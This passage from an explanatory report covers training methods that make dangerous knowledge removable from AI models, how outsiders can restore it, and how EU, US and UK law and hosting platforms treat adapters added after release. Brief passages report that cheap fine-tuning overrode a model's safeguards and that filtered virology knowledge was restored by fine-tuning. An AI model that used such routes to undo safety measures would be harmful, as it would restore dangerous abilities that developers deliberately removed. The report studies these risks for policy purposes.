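| Reserved weights, deleted after training | 92 million |

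The reserved weights slowed general learning by 5 or 6%, measured in computation, but the model kept more of its knowledge of medicine and chemistry than the strictest filter allowed. In a separate test with English and Spanish stories, the researchers left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about one million tokens.

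### One model with several switches

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small group of new units to each layer for every sensitive subject. Text on a subject always trains that subject's group, but trains the rest of the model only some of the time. During general training, GRAM occasionally switches on a random group so that the model works with or without the groups.

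The developer can then keep or delete each group separately. This would be more precise than current tiered access, which, Roland and colleagues note, gives a customer either everything a model can do or a weaker model.

In their first experiment, they trained models with 26 million weights on children's stories and treated four of the 48 topics as sensitive. The scores compare each model with a baseline model trained on all the stories. A score of 0.5 means the model predicts the text as well as the baseline did halfway through its training.

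| Method | Ordinary topics | Sensitive topics kept | Sensitive topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering, with a separate model for each version | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters on a filtered base model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Even with perfect filtering, the model scored 0.78 on the removed topics, because stories about aliens use most of the same language as other stories. The adapters scored lower partly because their model was weaker overall.

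The next experiment used models with 800 million weights and four realistic subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. GRAM again came close to filtering, with little loss of general ability and a fifth of the training computation. Adapters on a filtered base model now did about as well as GRAM, which suggests that a developer may not need a new training method. The developer could filter the base model, train an adapter on the sensitive material, and load that adapter only for approved users.

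Several of GRAM's groups worked well when switched on together, while adding adapters together made the model worse. GRAM also worked better when labels were missing. When the researchers removed half the labels, GRAM scored 0.60 on removed subjects (lower is better), while filtering and adapters both scored 0.85.

The results held for models with 50 million to five billion weights. Compared with a model trained on everything, larger models fell further behind on removed subjects and recovered less with fine-tuning, but they still performed better on those subjects than smaller models. The attack used only about half a million tokens per subject, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used, so the two results don't show equal resistance.

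Roland and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text, and they haven't tested whether the separation lasts through the post-training that turns a model into an assistant. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that the company hasn't applied GRAM to any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will.

### Finer divisions and separate services

In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) divided a model much more finely. They trained a model with a billion weights on Wikipedia and treated each of about six million articles as a separate source. In every layer, they trained 500 units on all the articles and gave each article its own selection of 100 more from a shared pool of 8,000. Switching off an article's selection removed facts that appeared only in that article, but not facts that appeared in several.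 The model did as well as an ordinary one on general language tests.

That suits a publisher who wants its article removed. It works less well for dangerous knowledge, which is often spread across many documents. The developer would have to treat the whole subject as one source, as the researchers did with the Harry Potter books. In that test, retraining reversed ordinary unlearning in fewer than ten steps, but the removal resisted it.

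*FlexOlmo* (2025) builds a model from parts, called experts, that different organisations train separately on their private data. Whoever runs the model can include or leave out any expert without further training. Combining a general expert with those from other data owners improved results by an average of 41% across 31 tasks. The design is meant to give organisations control over their data, but a developer could also use it to keep a virology expert on its own servers.

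Eric Drexler made a broader argument for separation in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposed that many AI services, each with a bounded task, could meet people's needs without a single general agent. A provider could then approve customers for one service at a time. Loadable skills make this arrangement cheaper to run, since one base model can support thousands of them. They also weaken the boundaries between services, because the model behind a harmless service may need only a small file to perform a harmful one.

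### When outsiders can make the missing part themselves

Withholding a part of the model helps only if others can't easily replace it. In Roland and colleagues' adapter experiment, the base model had trained on no virology papers. An adapter trained on about 40 million tokens of virology papers from a research repository brought it close to the level of a model trained on everything. Anyone with the published base model and the same papers could train a similar adapter.

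The Wikipedia experiment supports the same conclusion. The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, and 92 million were enough to restore what the model had lost. Removing knowledge therefore forces an outsider to repeat much of the original training on that subject, but this may be a tiny part of the model's total training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a similar case. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and other researchers later improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on those genomes.

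In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make it harder to teach a model what had been filtered out of its training data. While training models on the filtered data, they added steps designed to make the models worse at predicting medical text. For a model with a billion weights, restoring medical knowledge to the level of an unfiltered model then took more than 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. The trade-off between this protection and the model's other knowledge improved with model size.

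If this works at larger scales, it would give developers influence over what others can load into a published model. But the resistance would affect both people with bad intentions and a hospital that wants a medical adapter, and the developer could exempt the hospital only by giving it a different model.

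## How do laws and platforms treat a capability added after release?

Most laws on advanced AI apply to whoever trained the original model and hardly cover skills that someone adds later. The EU and three US states assign duties largely by how much computation went into training, and training an adapter takes far too little to trigger those duties. Rules based on a file's purpose or use cover more of these added skills. Hosting websites also ban some adapters, but the banned files tend to reappear elsewhere.

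A hypothetical case involves four parties. A company publishes a language model with eight billion weights. A hobbyist trains an adapter that makes the model more persuasive and uploads it to a website, which hosts it for anyone to download. A campaign consultant then combines this adapter with another that imitates the local way of speaking, and uses the model to talk with thousands of voters.

| Rule | Model company | Adapter maker | Host | Consultant |
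|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Yes | No | No | No |
| EU duties for high-risk uses (from December 2027 at the earliest) | Mostly no | Only if it supplies a complete system | No | Yes |
| Frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois | Only if the model is much larger | No | No | No |
| UK offence for image generators made for child abuse material, if the adapter were one | Not for a general model | Yes | If it knowingly supplies the file | Yes |
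| The host's own ban | No | Loses the listing | Enforces it | Keeps any copy already downloaded |

### The EU's one-third test

Under the EU's AI Act, the "provider" of a general-purpose model is roughly whoever develops it and puts it on the European market under their own name. The provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

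The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider too. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) try to settle this. A modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator of such a change, the Commission uses computation:

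computation for the modification > ⅓ × computation for the original training

The guidelines estimate computation for ordinary language models as 6 × P × D, where P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Suppose the hobbyist starts with Llama-3-8B, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and trains on another 10 million.

| | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---:|
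| Training the adapter, at most | 6 × 8 billion × 10 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ |
| Training Llama-3-8B | 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| One third of that | | 2.4 × 10²³ |

The hobbyist is below the threshold by a factor of 500,000. If the consultant merged 1,000 adapters of this size and counted all their training, the total would still be below the threshold by a factor of 500.

The number of weights appears on both sides of the test and cancels out, so the test compares only token counts. Someone fully fine-tuning Llama-3-8B would need more than five trillion tokens to become a provider by this measure. Adapter training uses about two-thirds as much computation per token, so the hobbyist would need 7.5 trillion. At the price Thinking Machines Lab charges for a model of this size, that would cost about $3.3 million, compared with $4.40 for the actual adapter.

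The Commission deliberately set a high threshold. In its guidelines, it acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold and describes it as mainly forward-looking. It reasons that a very large training run can change a model's risks in ways the original provider could not reasonably foresee. Anyone who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification and its training data, unless the base model has systemic risk, in which case the full set of risk duties applies.

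However, the computation used to train a small file is a poor measure of how much the file can change a model. Zhao and colleagues' household adapter cost about $37 to train and greatly improved a model's play. Stanford HAI reports that fine-tuning that cost less than 20 cents overrode many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards.

In principle, the European Commission could still treat the maker of a small adapter as a provider, because the underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly, and the one-third figure is only an indicator. The Commission's *General FAQ* makes this seem unlikely, since it says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original computation. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

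Some ways of adding an ability don't increase the estimate of a model's total training computation. Writing a skill document involves no training, and the guidelines let developers leave out the computation used for auxiliary models such as reward models, which score another model's answers. The selector that made a small Llama model about as persuasive as GPT-4o was a model of this kind.

### Who answers for a small modification in the EU?

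If the hobbyist isn't a provider, it is unclear who must keep the model's documentation accurate. In *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the law firm Orrick reads the guidelines as implying that the original company remains responsible, even for a change it didn't make. A possible exception is a modified model that someone releases under their own name. The Act doesn't require the modifier to tell the company anything, so the company could be responsible for an adapter it doesn't know about.

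Orrick's remedy is a contract in which the company can require its licensees to report modifications, allow audits and pay any fines that their changes cause. This is realistic for a business customer, but hardly for a hobbyist who downloads the weights anonymously. Such terms may also disqualify the company from the Act's exemptions for open-source models, which require a licence that lets anyone modify the model freely. However, the Commission accepts narrow safety restrictions on use if they are proportionate to a significant risk.

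The host has no provider duties here. In the guidelines' example, a party that develops a model and uploads it to another party's website is the provider. It is also unclear whether an adapter counts as a model, since it can't produce anything without its base model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that the Act never clearly defines "AI model", so it is uncertain whether the law covers some modified models.

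The Act also covers the consultant through its rules for high-risk AI, which includes systems intended to influence how people vote. These rules put duties on whoever provides the complete system, and a third party that substantially modifies an existing high-risk system becomes its provider. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains that retraining counts as a substantial modification only if the original assessment didn't plan for it. A company could therefore get regular adapter updates approved in advance.

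This approach puts the duty on someone who can test the model and adapters together, which nobody earlier in the chain can do. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a company that builds an agent on another company's model has to obtain the model's technical documentation and take its known limitations into account. But in this case the documentation would describe only the base model, so the consultant would have to find out what the adapters do. A 2026 amendment postponed the relevant duties to December 2027 at the earliest.

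Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine model providers that breach their duties, but enforcement has been light so far. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office relies mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use formal powers when those discussions fail.

### Three US state laws

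California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the largest models to disclose information about them and report serious safety incidents. California's law took effect in January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

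All three laws apply to "frontier models", which they define as general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that post-training could push a model over the threshold even if its first training run did not.

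None of the four parties in the persuasion case would have duties under these laws. Training Llama-3-8B took about 1/140 of the compute threshold, and training the adapter added only about one 200-millionth of the threshold.

The law is less clear when the base model is itself a frontier model. The modified version presumably remains one, because the original training still counts. But AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the text of SB 53, defines a "frontier developer" as a person who trained a frontier model and personally used, or intends to use, that much computing power. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written before the law passed, concluded that people who fine-tune someone else's model have no duties. A reader disagreed and asked why the original training wouldn't count towards the fine-tuner's total. The words "the person has used" support the newsletter's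 reading, though Cooley advises companies that modify frontier models to check whether the New York law covers them. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a hobbyist would not face them either way.

The newsletter also asked whether a developer must publish a new report when someone else substantially modifies its model. The enacted law requires a developer to publish a report before deploying a modified version. This suggests, but does not state, that developers must report only on versions they release themselves.

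Two other clauses affect how blame might be divided after an accident. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to the harm. That exclusion may rarely apply to adapters, because an adapter depends on the base model for nearly everything it does. New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets a large developer argue that another person was responsible.

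New York's original law also covered some models distilled from a frontier model. Lawmakers removed that clause in March 2026 to bring the law closer to California's. A distilled model now falls outside all three laws unless its own training uses more than 10²⁶ operations.

*Beyond Training* (2026) reports that existing computation thresholds count the computation used to train a model but not the computation used to run it. It cites research on four ways to get frontier abilities while staying below a threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model and using much more computation per answer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) states that regulators have no independent technical way to check the training figures developers report.

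The laws will probably cover more base models over time. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. California also requires a yearly review of its definitions, starting in January 2027. Its legislature acknowledged in the law that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks.

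### Rules about what a file is for

A law can regulate a file based on its intended purpose, regardless of the computation involved. The UK government took this approach in its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025. The bill makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse material, with a maximum sentence of five years. The definition includes both programs and electronic information, so it can cover a small adapter as well as a complete model.

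The adapter's maker commits this offence, and so does a person who downloads the adapter and keeps it. A company that releases a general image model doesn't commit it merely because someone else could misuse the model. Prosecutors don't have to interpret the numbers in the adapter file if its name, training images and advertised purpose show what it is for.

Testing a suspicious file is harder because generating the images would be a crime. In November 2025, the government proposed letting authorised organisations test whether models can generate them.

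Purpose-based offences like this suit the few kinds of file that have almost no legitimate purpose, but they work poorly for most skills. For example, the same persuasion adapter could help a health charity encourage vaccination and help a fraudster win a victim's trust. A ban on making the adapter would catch both, while a ban on fraud applies to the fraudster whether or not there is an adapter.

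### What hosting platforms ban

Websites can act faster than legislatures, and they have dealt with far more adapters. Many of the most troubling adapters make an image model produce pictures of a particular person. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants of this kind, mostly on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times, and 96% of the variants depicted women. Making one took as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a good home computer.

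Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face. A ban by one large site makes a file harder for casual users to find, but it can't delete the copies people already have.

Platforms also can't enforce such bans unless they can tell what a file does. An adapter that imitates an actress is usually labeled with her name so that people can find it. But a persuasion adapter might be labeled "friendly conversation style", and no existing scanner could reliably detect the false label from the adapter's weights. Skill documents are easier to check because they are text, yet their marketplaces have still let through thousands of malicious files.

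### Controls on exports and distillation

Governments have also tried to restrict the export of powerful AI abilities. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted published weights, so it would not have affected the company in the persuasion case. In May 2025, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

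Export controls on chips make it harder to train a leading base model, but they do little to stop someone adding a skill to a model that is already available. A single Nvidia H100 could train the hobbyist's adapter in about 15 minutes. The file would be tens of megabytes, small enough to email in two or three parts. A government that wants to control abilities by controlling hardware has to act before anyone publishes a capable base model.

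Distillation raises a similar problem for companies that keep their weights private. The main developers forbid customers from using it to build competing models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

Traffic on that scale is noticeable, but copying one narrow skill takes much less. Yu and colleagues needed fewer than 1,000 records of o3 at work, and that many requests would look much like ordinary use. A company's terms bind its customers but may not bind a stranger who later finds the answers in a public dataset. Measures against distillation are therefore more likely to slow a rival copying a whole model than a hobbyist copying one skill.

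Regulators mostly let companies decide how to treat a capability added after release. Under the EU guidelines, the estimate of a student model's training computation excludes the computation used to train its teacher but includes the computation used to generate answers that aren't public.

### Skill files made from people

Some skill files copy a person's expertise instead of a model's. Qian and Yu (2026), in *When workers become 'skills'*, describe one called "Zhang Xuefeng.skill", which someone published on GitHub after the death of Zhang, a well-known Chinese adviser on university admissions. Its creator drew on Zhang's books, interviews and other public material, and claimed that the file captured his way of thinking and could answer questions in his voice. Many people asked whether this was a memorial or a form of theft.

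Employers have a more obvious financial reason to make such files. Qian and Yu cite reports that Chinese firms used former employees' chat histories, documents and past decisions to train digital workers that continue those employees' tasks. They also cite a Reuters report that Meta tracks its employees' clicks and keystrokes to help build agents.

Qian and Yu argue that existing law leaves three questions open: who owns a person's working knowledge once it is in a file, who may use and profit from it, and who is responsible for the results. Data protection law covers personal data, and copyright covers written works, but neither clearly covers someone's judgement or work habits. A former employee may have no right to refuse the file's use and no share in the benefits. A model using the file may also give bad advice that people attribute to the employee, who has no way to correct it.

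There is also a reasonable case against giving people ownership of the techniques they develop. If every useful technique belonged to the person who developed it, most training manuals would be unlawful. Employers generally own the documents that staff write for them, and departing workers have long left notes for their successors. Anyone may read Zhang's books and teach his methods, because copyright protects a book's wording, not its ideas.

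A file that records how to process an invoice takes little that is personal, even if one employee worked out the procedure, but a file that answers in Zhang's name and manner borrows his reputation. Removing the name and the imitation would address much of the objection and keep the advice. For employees, the more serious issue is bargaining power. The most useful content in skill documents tends to be specific procedures and the quirks of particular systems, which years of work messages contain. A worker who knows that these messages may be used to build a replacement has good reason to want a say before the employer collects them, or to stop writing things down.

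Qian and Yu recommend consent, a share of the benefits, and records that make responsibility traceable. They point to a draft Chinese regulation on "digital human" services, which distinguishes between technology providers, service providers, users and distribution platforms. The draft would make users share some duties with the service provider, such as disclosing identity and reviewing content. It comes closer than the EU or US rules to giving each of the four parties duties.

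### Proposals for closing the gaps

One proposal is to base duties on what a modified model can do, regardless of how much training the modification took. Duties would then apply to an adapter that has a large effect even if it took little training, but not to a heavily trained adapter that has no effect. The EU's guidelines already contain this principle, and the Commission has left open the possibility of using benchmarks in future.

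Someone has to run the tests, which is a problem when anyone can modify a model. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, point out that a proper evaluation may need outside experts for an extended period, and that it is hard to require this of scattered developers who may be anonymous. A hobbyist also can't know before training whether the result will cross a regulatory threshold. California's reviewers have to prefer definitions that people can apply in advance and outsiders can verify. A computation threshold is easy to apply in advance but hard for outsiders to verify, while a test of ability is easier to verify but hard to apply in advance. A workable compromise might require tests only for adapters trained on a short list of subjects, such as dangerous biology.

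Another idea is a registry where the maker of an adapter records its base model, training data, purpose and file hash. The company behind the base model would then learn about modifications that nobody currently has to report, and hosts could block a file that had caused harm elsewhere. The burden on makers would be small if websites collected this information at upload. But people with bad intentions would not register, and changing a single number in a blocked file gives it a new hash. Hypernetworks add to the problem because they can generate a new adapter every time someone edits a document. A registry is therefore more useful for tracing honest mistakes than for stopping deliberate misuse.

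Regulating hosts has a practical advantage over regulating adapter makers, because there are far fewer hosts. The law could require hosts to verify uploaders, respond to complaints within a fixed time and tell people if a file they downloaded was harmful. These demands are modest, but screening every file for dangerous abilities would be much harder, because current tools miss many bad files and flag many good ones. If hosts were fined for the harmful files they missed, they would probably remove anything doubtful, including adapters that safety researchers make to study misbehaviour. Small sites might close, and the uploads would move to sites that ignore the law.

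Liability for modifiers would make whoever changes a model pay for the harm the change causes. The argument is that this person chose the training data and is better placed than the original developer to test the result. This works well for companies that sell adapters, but badly when the maker is anonymous or has no money. It also works badly when two adapters are harmless separately but harmful together, because neither maker caused the damage alone. In that case, whoever combined them would be a more sensible defendant.

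Lawmakers could instead hold the original developer responsible for foreseeable modifications. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, was a partial step toward this. thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* explains that developers would have had to plan for risks from post-training changes and from models derived from their own. Being held responsible would give a company a strong reason to test what others could add before it publishes any weights. The objection is that no developer can yet make published weights resist every later change, so strict liability might end the release of capable open-weight models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February 2026, would instead protect developers from liability for critical harms if they published safety documents and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. If the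 adapter's maker were also untraceable, the victims might have nobody to sue.

All of these proposals would make some useful work harder. Chan and colleagues note that independent researchers need to fine-tune models to find out how they behave, and that volunteers have adapted models to languages with too few speakers to interest a large company. They also argue that if only wealthy companies and states could adapt the best models, they would gain too much influence over what the public reads and believes. New York exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state, but that doesn't help independent researchers or these volunteers.

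Exempting makers whose adapters have few downloads or earn no money would protect most of these people. It would also exempt an adapter that one person makes for private use, which registries and hosts can't reach either. In that case, the law has to rely on penalties for the harm itself and on decisions the developer made before releasing the base model.
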